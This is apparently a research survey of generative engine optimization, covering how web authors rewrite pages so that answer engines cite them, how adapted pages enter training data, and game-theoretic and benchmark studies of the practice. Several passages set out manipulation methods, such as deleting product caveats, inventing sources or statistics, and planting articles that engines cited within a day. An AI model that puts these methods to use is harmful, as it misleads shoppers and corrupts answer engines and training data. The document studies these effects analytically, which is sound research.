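# When web authors adapt to language models and models retrain on the adapted web

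## How models and web pages shape each other

Language models learn from text on the public web, and many people now ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Companies, publishers and individuals who depend on being found online have therefore begun to write for models as well as for human readers. This practice is known commercially as generative engine optimization (GEO), which means editing pages so that answer engines cite them more often or more prominently. An answer engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with web search, retrieves web pages and uses a language model to write an answer from them, usually with citations. Crawlers also collect the edited pages, and developers train later models partly on the collected text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of training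 text for language models and estimates that about a quarter of crawlable pages already contain text that a model wrote or revised.

Search engines set off a similar contest a generation earlier. When ranking came to depend on the words in a page and the links pointing to it, publishers repeated keywords and traded links, search companies changed their ranking rules, and publishers adjusted again. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) treats this as a game in which publishers see one ranking and modify their documents to do better in the next. Search engine optimization carries over only partly to language models, which take facts and phrasing from pages as well as sorting them. The pages that succeed also differ. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same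 searches, although about half came from websites that did appear there.

### Once round the loop

A web author here means anyone who publishes pages and gains when a model cites or repeats them. One example is a small company that makes noise-cancelling headphones. A developer deploys a model in an answer engine, and a shopper asks it for headphones under $200 that will last a long flight. The answer recommends three brands, all rivals of the company. The company, or an agency it hires, starts asking the engine the same question every day and recording which brands the answers name and which pages they cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 GEO firms and found that most advertise this kind of monitoring. Among the English-language firms that disclosed a price, starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

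The maker compares its own page with the cited ones to find what its page lacks. Some gaps are easy to spot. In tests on six models, *What Gets Cited* (2026) found four defects that could each keep a page from being cited, whatever its other strengths: the wrong topic, no price, an old date, and a low place in the list of sources. The maker can fix the first three in an afternoon.

It may fix them by adding the price, a current date and a measured battery life, which also help the shopper. It may also delete the remark that the battery lasts 20 hours only with noise cancelling switched off, or disguise its sales page as an independent buyer's guide. Each of these changes produces an adapted page, meaning a page changed to influence a model. An author whose changes raise exposure without making the page more useful or accurate is a manipulator. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested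 misleading rewrites of this sort on 600 shopping requests, including some for headphones. The most effective raised the rate at which a flawed product reached the top three recommendations by 83.2 percentage points.

The engine may pick up the new page within days, and rivals who notice will edit theirs. This quick cycle of answers and edits can run for many rounds while the model stays the same. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds against a fixed model.

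Web pages also affect models through a slower cycle, in which they become training data. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, copies a large sample of the web every month, including the maker's page. Teams that assemble training sets filter these copies to remove duplicates, spam and garbled text, but the filters miss some. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one page of machine-made nonsense from a Common Crawl capture into FineWeb, a public training set. A website had served the page to crawlers to waste their time, and the language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. FineWeb kept only 3.0% of the archived pages of that kind, but a fluent product page should pass more easily.

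Then a developer trains a new model on what remains. This step is routine. For example, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), for which the developers moved to more recent snapshots of the English web, refreshed the Korean web text and generated new synthetic text with other models. Once the new model is in service, shoppers ask it about headphones, and the headphone maker checks the answers again. None of these studies follows an adapted page through the full loop. Each covers one part, so any account of the whole loop has to combine them.

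### Two routes from a page to an answer

In retrieval, the engine finds the headphone page when a user asks a question, and the model reads the page before writing its answer. Training on that page and others like it changes the model's parameters beforehand, so the model mentions the brand without retrieving a page.

Chen and Koudas could roughly separate the influence of search from that of training. They collected 90 days of answers to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, then sent the questions again through an interface that lists the pages each search returned. All 22,315 addresses they saw ChatGPT cite came from its own search results, so no page was cited because of training alone. By contrast, in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, no cited page mentioned that brand. Some of those names may still have come from the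 web, since ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question and cited three. But among brands with equal support from cited pages, the odds of a mention were 5.8 times as high for those the model also recommended with search switched off, which suggests that training had an effect.

Retrieval can bring new web pages into a model's answers within hours. Liu and colleagues invented a concept, published articles about it on platforms that answer engines already tended to cite, and queried ten engines daily. Eight cited the articles within a week, the quickest after about 24 hours. In a separate trial, they paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a fictitious research method. The vendor had 13 posts online in 28 minutes, and one engine cited them within the following hour. No developer retrains a model in an hour, so retrieval accounts for the whole effect. However, the invented concept had no competing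 pages, unlike a topic such as headphones. On a topic that people already discussed, the engines cited the planted articles in 18.8% of answers after the first citation, compared with 62.9% for the invented concept.

The gains also fade. When the researchers deleted their articles, citations dropped, though some engines kept citing the missing pages for days. Newer pages have an advantage when a question is about recent matters. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that, among cited pages with a known date, 61% of those cited for time-sensitive questions were less than 30 days old, compared with 32% across all questions. An author who wants to stay visible therefore has reason to keep publishing, which adds more adapted pages to the web.

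The training route takes at least months. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found its nonsense page in a FineWeb release whose crawls ended in June 2025, well over a year before the study appeared. A single page also has little effect. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) draws on earlier work which found that models recall names roughly in proportion to how often the names occur in the training text, and recall rare ones badly. Reviews, forum threads and retailers' listings together will outweigh anything on the maker's own site. When a model names a brand from its training, the answer has no link to show where the association came from. The maker cannot learn whether a crawler took its page, whether a filter kept it, or whether it made any difference.

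Most of the incentive to adapt pages therefore comes from retrieval, where an author can change a page and count citations within days. This is an inference from what authors can observe, and it fits little-known brands best because they depend on retrieval, while well-known brands can also benefit from what models retain. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that, for GPT, brands seldom mentioned in earlier answers appeared in 0.9% of answers when their own website was not among the material shown and in 25.1% when it was. For brands often mentioned in earlier answers, the rates were 32.0% and 82.0%. Past mentions can reflect both training and habitual retrieval, so these figures do not isolate the effect of memory. Chen and Koudas found a similar contrast between markets. A cited third-party page that named a small software vendor multiplied the odds of a mention by 39.7, compared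 with 4.2 for large internet providers.

Yet the training route has the long-run effect, because it changes the model that the next round of authors will face. It also affects retrieval. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of the cases where the underlying model recommended that brand without searching, against 11% otherwise, so once a model has learned a brand in training, ChatGPT may search for it by name. Chen and Koudas present this as a hypothesis. They did not alter any model's memory, and famous brands also differ from obscure ones in size, coverage and links. If the hypothesis is right, pages written to win citations now also influence searches after the model is retrained, even if their authors never considered training.

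### Adapted pages and AI-written text

The estimate of a quarter of crawlable pages refers to AI-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or revised for any purpose. Adapted pages are a different set. A copywriter who rewords headings by hand to match shoppers' questions produces an adapted page with no AI-written text. A retailer who has a model correct the grammar in a catalogue publishes AI-written text without trying to influence any model's answers. The sets overlap when the headphone maker asks a model to rewrite its page for citation.

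Software that detects AI-written text is a poor guide to whether a text has been optimized for answer engines. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,200 texts of known origin, some of them optimized, from both human and machine originals. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, seemed to pick out the optimized texts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.876. But its false-alarm rate on texts that nobody had optimized differed by 76.7 percentage points between human and machine originals. GPTZero, another detector, caught only 7.4% of the texts that people had optimized by hand.

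Chu and colleagues then trained a detector to disregard ordinary AI polishing. It flagged 8.90% of 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. Among pages with a declared modification date, the share rose from 7.02% for 2024 to 16.36% for 2026. Part of that rise could come from the spread of AI-written text, because the improved detector's false-alarm rate still differed by 10.8 points between human and machine originals. These shares are not directly comparable with the quarter that Visokay and colleagues report, which is for the crawlable web at large rather than the pages that searches retrieve.

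### What repeated retraining can lead to

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose deployment changes the data they are supposed to fit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that makes its own forecast wrong by sending every driver down the same quiet road. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) counts language models trained on earlier models' output as another case. The headphone maker is an example of what *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls an adversarial feedback loop, also known as strategic classification, in which people react to a model to get a better result from it.

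The definitions here follow *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data produced after the previous one was deployed. The distribution map, written D(θ), is the rule that gives the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is deployed. Here, those data are the web that authors write in response to the model. In its basic form, the map depends only on the deployed model, which is a simplification because the real web keeps old pages. A stable point is a model that is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss, or average prediction error, when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces.

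An invented example shows that stable and optimal points can differ. Suppose that a type of headphones lasts 20 hours, and that a model gives a single figure for the battery life that product pages claim. Makers adjust their claims in response to the model and also exaggerate, so the claims average five hours more than the midpoint between the true battery life and the model's figure. If the first model gives 20 hours, the pages average 25. The next model then gives 25, and the pages rise to 27.5. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 30. At 30 the model's figure matches the pages, so 30 is the stable point.

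Now suppose the claims also scatter more widely as the model's figure rises, with a variance of twice that figure, and let the loss be the average squared gap between the model's figure and the claims. At 30 the loss is 60, all of it from scatter. If the model gave 26, the pages would average 28 and the loss would be 56, with 4 from the gap and 52 from scatter. No other figure gives a lower loss, so 26 is the optimal point. But a developer who started there and retrained would move to 28 and then on towards 30. "Optimal" refers only to fitting the pages, and both 26 and 30 are well above the true figure of 20.

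This report considers three possible outcomes of the loop. Convergence means that successive models stop changing, which a theorem guarantees when the data change little enough in response to the model. Degradation means that the diversity or accuracy of model output falls from one generation to the next; this is called model collapse when the cause is repeated training on model output. Entrenchment means that manipulators' pages get more exposure than honest pages of equal merit, and that this advantage persists or grows from round to round.

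These outcomes can occur together, and models can converge even when the result is bad. They do so in the battery example, where a maker who truthfully states 20 hours now appears to sell headphones with a third less battery life than normal, while makers who exaggerate lose nothing when the developer next retrains the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because data gathered there cannot refute the model that helped produce them, so the developer would see no warning. Exposing the error would take evidence from outside the loop, such as a laboratory test of the batteries.

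## How an author changes a page to suit a model

An author deciding whether to rewrite a page has to weigh the benefit of a citation against the effort of rewriting. Researchers on strategic classification studied this kind of decision before answer engines existed, and spam was an early case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) lists Brückner and Scheffer (2011) among the first to model spam filtering as a game in which the filter's designer moves first and the senders respond. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) then formulated the theory in the form that later work builds on.

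### When a change pays for itself

Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which the first player publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects. The second player starts with features x and may change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), choosing the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). On the web, the first player is the developer of an answer engine, x is the page as it stands, and acceptance is a citation. In the game, f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f by 2. A player who faces rejection therefore makes the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance if its cost is below 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

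Suppose, for example, that an engine scores pages about headphones from 0 to 100 and cites those that score 70 or more. A citation is worth $2,000 to the author, and each extra point costs $100. A headphone maker whose page scores 60 can reach 70 for $1,000 and come out $1,000 ahead, so it edits the page. It stops at 70 because further points bring in nothing. A maker whose page scores 45 would have to spend $2,500 to gain $2,000, so it leaves the page alone. Editing is profitable only for pages that score above 50 and below 70. Those pages all rise to 70, and the engine's score no longer distinguishes them from pages that scored 70 without edits.

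The developer can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 90. If a score of 70 correctly marked the pages that deserved a citation, and editing changes a page's score but not its merit, this works. Authors will pay for almost 20 points, so the pages that end up with citations are those that started above 70, and the engine again cites the right pages. But authors whose pages started between 70 and 90 now pay up to $2,000 for a citation they used to get free. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* points to several works that also found that a classifier that resists gaming better can put a heavier burden on the people it judges.

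Answer engines differ from this game in two ways, the first of which is how the reward depends on the score. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) separates models where the player only wants to pass a threshold from models where the payoff rises with the score. Answer engines combine the two, because only a few pages get through the search to the model, and those that do can get more or less space in the answer. When the payoff rises steadily, authors also change pages that are far from the threshold. If each point brought in $100 and adding d points cost $2.50 × d², every author would add 20 points whatever the page's starting score, and the pages would stay in the same order.

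The other departure is that a web author cannot see f. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies players who must estimate the classifier from examples, much as the headphone maker does when it compares its page with the ones the engine cites. In the example above, a maker at 60 that believes the threshold is 65 spends $500 and gets no citation, while one that believes it is 75 spends $500 more than it needed to. Podimata notes that researchers have not settled on a standard model of this partial knowledge. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy protects a classifier for long, since outsiders can learn about it from its decisions.

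### Better pages and pages that only look better

In the game above, changing features never changes what the player deserves. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads. By contrast, a manufacturer that measures its product's battery life and publishes the figure gives shoppers true information. The incentive is the same in both cases, so the theory needs a way to distinguish them.

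In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a person who divides limited effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees and rewards only the features. In one example, a review site ranks restaurants by both ratings and visits. An owner can pay for good reviews to raise the ratings, or pay people to turn up to raise the visits. Improving the restaurant raises both, so a ranking that balances them gives the owner more reason to improve it.

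The same reasoning applies to the headphone page, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose an engine can reward a page for measurements and references. In an hour, the maker can test its headphones and add two of each, invent three measurements, or add three irrelevant references. If the engine gives one point per measurement and nothing for references, inventing measurements earns three points and testing earns two, so the maker does better by inventing them. If the engine gives one point for each measurement and each reference, testing earns four points and either trick earns three, so the maker tests its headphones.

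Now suppose that each trick becomes faster and yields five items an hour. Half an hour on each gives 2.5 measurements and 2.5 references, which is more of both than honest testing gives, so no choice of weights can make testing the better strategy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, an evaluator can induce the effort it wants unless people can score better by putting that effort into something else. They also proved that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. A language model can write plausible figures in seconds but doesn't speed up a battery test, so it pushes authors towards the case where no weights can favor testing.

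Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, say that a rule encourages improvement if average quality rises after people respond to it, and gaming otherwise. Whether quality rises depends on whether the rewarded feature causes quality. Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more become more skilled if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled people merely tend to contribute more. On a product page, a correct price is useful in itself, while a recent date is usually a sign that somebody maintains the page. An author can fix an old date, one of the defects listed in *What Gets Cited*, without changing anything else on the page.

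Miller and colleagues show that a rule rewarding only a sign of quality can either raise or lower quality itself, so avoiding such rules is not always the right choice for developers. In their example, people can raise the sign directly, do the underlying work, or both. If doing the work makes the sign easier to raise, people do more of both, and quality rises. For instance, a maker with test results can fill in a detailed comparison table more easily than one who has to invent consistent figures. If the work makes the sign harder to raise, people do less of it, and quality falls. With particular numbers in their formula, the same rule raises quality by one unit in the first case and lowers it by one in the second.

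Miller and colleagues also proved that designing a rule that leads to improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause quality and which only accompany it. An engine trained on existing pages has learned which features accompany quality, whether or not they cause it. An author can manipulate the engine by adding features that accompany quality without causing it, and the same author may do this in one paragraph and add real information in the next.

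### The first measurements and their critics

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and ran the first large test of it. They collected 10,000 questions, held back 1,000 for testing, and fetched the top five Google results for each question. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

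*GEO* mainly measures the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page. If a sentence cites several pages, its words are divided equally among them. A second measure gives more weight to sentences near the top of the answer. An earlier version of the paper gives results for each type of edit. A page with no edits scored 19.8, about what one page in five would get by chance. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.1, adding statistics to 25.5, adding references to 25.3, and making the prose smoother to 24.4. Stuffing the page with keywords left the score at 19.8. The final version reports gains of up to 40%, and up to 37% on Perplexity.

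A gain in visibility doesn't show whether an author has improved a page or gamed the model. In one example, a page's visibility rose by 132.4% after the rewriting model attributed a sentence about Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". The visibility measure doesn't depend on whether such a group exists.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested the same sort of edits more widely and got much less encouraging results. They used over 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents in six domains, three for recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and three for answering questions (from web searches, news and debates). They took most of their editing methods from Aggarwal and colleagues and added two. One combines the other edits and improves the layout, and the other puts a short summary, written for language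 models, at the top of the page. They measured how many places the page moved up in the answer's citations after the edit.

A later study tested nine methods in six domains and reported a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini in only three of the 54 combinations. The summary moved retail products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined edit moved retail products up by 0.18. No method produced a significant gain in question answering, or in any domain with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some edits appeared to do harm. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the original study, moved pages down by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates. The summary's gain in retail is an average across products, of which 61.0% stayed where they were, 26.2% rose and 12.8% fell.

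Puerto and colleagues then changed only the order in which the model received the documents. Putting a page first moved its citation up by 2.77 places in retail, 1.89 in video games and 0.70 in news, the domain with the smallest effect. An author cannot choose that position directly, because the search system that runs before the model sets it. Ordinary search ranking therefore still matters a good deal to anyone who wants a citation.

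### How two measures can disagree about the same edit

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from what they measured. A hypothetical answer has five sentences of 40 words, each citing a different page. The author of the third page adds detail, and in the new answer the third sentence has 80 words. The page's share rises from 40 words in 200 (20%) to 80 in 240 (33%), a relative gain of two thirds. Its citation is still third, so Puerto and colleagues would record no gain. The version of the word count that favours early sentences also rises by two thirds, because the third sentence has the same weight as before.

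The two studies are compatible because a page can take up more of an answer without moving forward in it. Puerto and colleagues make the stronger claim that the position-weighted scores in the original study generally fell, and therefore agree with their own results. The table in the earlier version of *GEO* doesn't support this. Adding quotations raised the position-weighted score from 19.6 to 27.6, almost exactly as much as it raised the plain word share.

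The measure an author should care about depends on the business. A publisher that wants its account of a subject to reach readers may value the extra words. The headphone maker probably cares more about coming first in a list of three, because shoppers tend to look at the top.

### Letting a model find out what engines prefer

Later studies report better results from replacing hand-picked edits with preferences learned from the engines' behaviour. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a system that learns these preferences automatically. For each question, it takes the two pages whose visibility in the answer differs most and asks a language model to explain the difference. It condenses the explanations from thousands of questions into a short list of rules, and a model then rewrites other pages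 to follow them. One rule is to cover the topic comprehensively. Another, specific to shopping questions, is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

On a set of research questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AutoGEO raised a page's score from 20.18 to 43.76, so one page out of five supplied over two fifths of the answer. The best of the older edits reached 27.75. AutoGEO's gains were smaller with GPT-4o mini (19.49 to 35.48) and Claude 3 Haiku (20.18 to 30.51). The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35.99%, matches the average of two results on Gemini (50.99% for the full system and 20.99% for a cheaper one). Both results compare AutoGEO with the best older edit, and the gain over an unedited page is larger. All of these scores are shares of words, so they don't contradict what Puerto and colleagues found about citation order.

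An edit that raises a page's score with one model may do almost nothing with another. Wu and colleagues repeated the older edits on the questions that Aggarwal and colleagues had assembled, but with Gemini writing the answers and a different collection of pages. Adding statistics raised the score only from 19.44 to 19.85, compared with 19.8 to 25.5 in the earlier test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Quotations still helped, but less than before.

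The AutoGEO paper also evaluates the quality of the answers, which most work on GEO leaves out. On Gemini, an automated grading system rated the answers to the research questions as slightly clearer and more insightful after AutoGEO's rewriting. But on Claude 3 Haiku, precision, one of two measures of how faithful the answers were to their sources, fell from 96.51 to 84.98.

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, returned to measuring rank and used newer models. They adapted 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 test requests, they had a model rewrite one randomly chosen listing, and five models ranked all ten listings before and after the rewrite. The rewriting model did not see the shopper's request, just as a real seller would not.

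The simplest method was to ask a chatbot, in one sentence, to make the description more likely to rank above similar products. The result depended heavily on the chatbot. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a listing up by 0.56 and 0.57 places on average across the five ranking models, while rewrites by GPT-4o mini moved it down by 0.36. Puerto and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for all their rewriting, so some of their poor results may be due to that model's weakness at the task.

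Bagga and colleagues then wrote fifteen more detailed prompts, each asking for a particular style, and gave them to GPT-4.1. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence request with the same model. Asking for an authoritative tone, which is common GEO advice, lowered a listing by 1.40 places when GPT-5 did the ranking. Finally, they automated the search for a good prompt by having a model read the results after each of twenty batches of tests and revise the prompt. Of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranking model, 63 improved.

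That count makes the results look better than they are, because it compares each prompt with its own starting point. The largest improvements, of over four places, came from a prompt for a short story, which the researchers had included because they expected it to fail. The best of the optimized prompts raised listings only about 0.3 places above the originals, on average across the five ranking models. When GPT-5 did the ranking, eleven of the fifteen optimized prompts left listings slightly lower than the unedited originals. GPT-5 edited listings better with a one-sentence instruction than GPT-4.1 did with an optimized prompt.

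The prompts started out very different, but after optimization they were alike, asking for factual, easily scanned text in the words a buyer would use. Three volunteers rated 100 rewrites made with one of the optimized prompts for faithfulness to the original listing, and the average score was 91.1 out of 100. This is some evidence that the search mostly found better ways to present true information rather than ways to game the ranking, at least when the ranking models were also instructed to point out misleading descriptions.

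### Getting past the search stage

All the experiments so far fix the set of pages in advance, so an edited page always reaches the model. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare GEO methods. In a live engine, however, the search has to retrieve the edited page again, and the edit may make that less likely.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, tested ten kinds of edit to the body text of pages in a complete search engine. They built the engine with about 171,000 web documents, a keyword search, a model that reorders the results, and GPT-5-mini to write the answers. On average, the edits lowered the share of pages that the final answer cited from 0.50 to 0.47. AutoGEO's rewriting, which was very effective when the page was sure to reach the model, lowered it to 0.39. Its long rewrites diluted the words that people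 search for. Other edits replaced those words, for instance changing "sleeping" to "somnolence".

Two features of the design make these losses look larger than they may be in practice. First, the researchers tested only pages that had already reached the final ten, so at that stage an edited page could keep its place or lose it, but never gain one. Even neutral changes would push some pages out, and 5.8% of the pages slipped from tenth to eleventh, just below the cutoff, as in the headphone example. Second, the losses depended on the kind of search. With keyword search, AutoGEO cut the share of pages in the top 20 from 0.58 to 0.37, but with a search that matches meaning, the share fell only from 0.68 to 0.66.

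Editing the page's title, description, headings and machine-readable labels worked better than editing its body. It raised the share of pages in the top 20 from 0.58 to 0.71 on average, and the share with a citation from 0.50 to 0.52. A method that tailored its edits to each stage of the engine reached a citation share of 0.58. These results fit the large effect of position that Puerto and colleagues found, since the search system has to rank a page highly before the page can appear early in the model's input.

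The age of the models matters as well, because an author today faces newer ones than any of these studies used.

| Study | Models that wrote or ranked the answers | Age in December 2026 | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Over three and a half years | Share of the answer's words |
| Puerto and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Over two years | Order of citations |
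| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku | One and a half to nearly three years | Share of the answer's words |
| Bagga and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick | About one to one and a half years | Place in a ranking of ten |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Over a year | Whether the answer cited the page |

Newer models could make the results stronger or weaker. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini suggests that newer models are better at editing. But their rankings may also be harder to improve through editing, since GPT-5 didn't rank most of the optimized rewrites any higher, while Llama 4 Maverick ranked nearly all of them higher on the same listings.

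### When everyone makes the same change

When one author finds a useful edit, others will soon use it too. Puerto and colleagues therefore increased the number of pages using the same edit from one in ten to all ten, testing the two methods that had worked in retail and video games. The first page to adopt an edit gained the most. The gain per adopter shrank steadily as more pages adopted the edit, and it approached zero once all ten had it.

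The end of that curve follows largely from arithmetic. One page can move up a ranking only if another moves down, so the average change across all ten pages must be zero whatever their authors do. The experiment also shows that the gain falls steadily as more authors adopt the edit, without recovering at any point. An author keeps the advantage only until rivals copy the edit.

An average change of zero can include large changes for individual pages. The earlier version of *GEO* reports a test in which all five pages for each question received the same treatment. When all of them added references, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, while the top page lost 30.3%. Quotations and statistics had similar effects. The researchers saw this as good news for small websites, which often rank low. However, the same absolute gain is a larger percentage for a page that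 starts with a small share, and the result comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may not hold for current engines. Puerto and colleagues report only the average gain for adopters, which would not show such a shift.

When every author adapts a page, they may all spend money without gaining citations. In the earlier example with a steadily rising payoff, each author spent $1,000 to add 20 points, and the pages stayed in the same order. If citations depend on that order, the spending gained the authors none. Bagga and colleagues let only one seller rewrite at a time, so they leave open whether authors would keep paying in equilibrium. The effect on shoppers depends on what the authors add. The ranking stays the same whether all ten makers publish a measured battery life or invent one, but shoppers can compare the headphones properly only if the figures are measured.

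## Whether competing authors settle while the model stays fixed

Puerto and colleagues measured how the gain from an edit shrinks as rivals copy it, but no author in their test could react to the others' edits. On the web, rivals do react, and each reaction can give the first author a reason to edit again. Endless rewriting would be a problem for the authors and also for the theory of retraining, because the distribution map D(θ) is defined on the assumption that authors respond to a deployed model θ with a definite set of pages. If they keep rewriting, the pages a crawler collects depend on when it visits, and so does the next model.

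### A game played with points

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this competition as a game. Each page and the user's question are points in the same space, with coordinates between 0 and 1. Search systems similarly convert texts into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts about similar things. The distance d between two points is the average squared difference between their coordinates, so it never exceeds 1.

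The engine takes the k pages closest to the question, out of n, and produces the answer

y = α × (average of the k pages) + (1 − α) × z

where z is the model's own belief, meaning the answer it would give without any pages, and α is the weight of the pages. An attribution rule, which determines how the engine divides citations among pages, then gives author i a share rᵢ. The shares add up to 1, and pages closer to the answer get more. The author's payoff is

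uᵢ = rᵢ − λ × d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

where xᵢ⁰ is the author's original page and xᵢ is the current one. The cost λ × d is the price of drifting from what the author wanted to publish. A maker that turns its product page into a general guide to long flights may win citations, but the page no longer sells headphones. The author bears this cost for as long as the page differs from the original.

The game extends one for ordinary search engines that Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *The Search for Stability*. In that game, web authors compete to make their pages close to the question, which they cannot change. In an answer engine, they compete to be close to the answer, which moves whenever a retrieved page changes.

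### What counts as settling

Authors edit one at a time. Each may make any edit that raises its payoff by more than a small amount ε, even if a better edit exists. This process, called better-response dynamics, stops when no author has such an edit. The authors have then reached an approximate pure Nash equilibrium. It is approximate because authors ignore gains of ε or less, and pure because each author keeps one page instead of choosing among several at random.

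Potential games always reach such a state. In a potential game, each collection of pages has a single number, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an author's payoff when that author edits. Every edit therefore raises the potential by more than ε. Since the potential cannot rise without limit, the edits must eventually stop, whatever order the authors act in. Authors may also settle in a game without a potential, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

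### When the closest page takes every citation

Under a winner-takes-all rule, the page closest to the answer gets all the citations, and tied pages share them equally. Suppose a review site and two headphone makers, A and B, compete over one question. On a scale where 1 matches the question exactly, the review site's page is at 1 and both makers' original pages are at 0. The engine averages the two pages closest to the question and gives its own belief no weight, and λ is 1. The numbers are illustrative, but the sequence comes from a proof by Dekel and colleagues.

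| Edit | A's page | B's page | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A moves towards the question | 0.3 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B moves further | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| A returns to its original page | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.14 |
| B returns to its original page | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At the start, all three pages are equally far from the answer, so each gets a third of the citations. A edits its page and gets it into the answer alongside the review, and the two share the citations. B then edits its page and displaces A. A goes back to its original page, since it is penalized for drifting from it and no longer gets any citations. B then has no reason to stay so far from its own original, so it moves back too. Each edit benefits its author at the time, but together the edits return the pages to where they started. Dekel and colleagues prove that this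 game has no pure Nash equilibrium, so no arrangement of the three pages would end the editing.

Madmon and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated search. Two publishers kept changing their pages just enough to outrank each other, until one gave up and moved back towards its original page. The winner then retreated as far as it could without losing first place, which led the loser to compete again.

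In another example from Dekel and colleagues, three authors have pages at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the answer is the plain average of all three. The author at 0.5 moves to 0.65, midway between the others. The average is now also 0.65, so this author gets every citation. The author at 0.6 then moves to 0.675 and gets them all instead. The pages close in on 0.667 and soon differ by less than any reader would notice, yet every edit still moves all the citations to a different author. This instability hardly matters for retraining, because a crawler would find nearly the same text at any time, but the makers' cycle does matter because B's page swings between 0 and 0.6.

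### Rules that share citations out

Softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into shares, here makes each author's share proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the distance between page and answer and β sets how strongly the rule favors the closest page. At β = 0 all pages get equal shares, and as β grows the rule approaches winner-takes-all. Dekel and colleagues prove that softmax guarantees a potential game only when β is 0, and that for large enough β some games contain endless cycles. In the makers' example, each of the four edits still raises the payoff of whoever makes it at β = 20. At β = 1, A's first edit would lower its payoff from 0.33 to 0.27, so A would not make it.

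The linear rule gives each page an equal share, 1/n, plus or minus an amount proportional to the difference between its distance from the answer and the other pages' average distance. If the engine uses every page (k = n), the result is a potential game, and authors always settle. The potential is highest when pages are close to the model's belief z, close to one another and close to their originals. Suppose there are five authors, λ = 0.5 and the rule is the steepest linear one allowed. If the answer depends only on z, each page ends up 29% of the way from its original to z. If the answer depends only on the pages, each ends up 23% of the way from its original to the average of the originals, so the pages only become more alike. The question does not appear in the potential, so authors move towards the question only to the extent that z reflects it.

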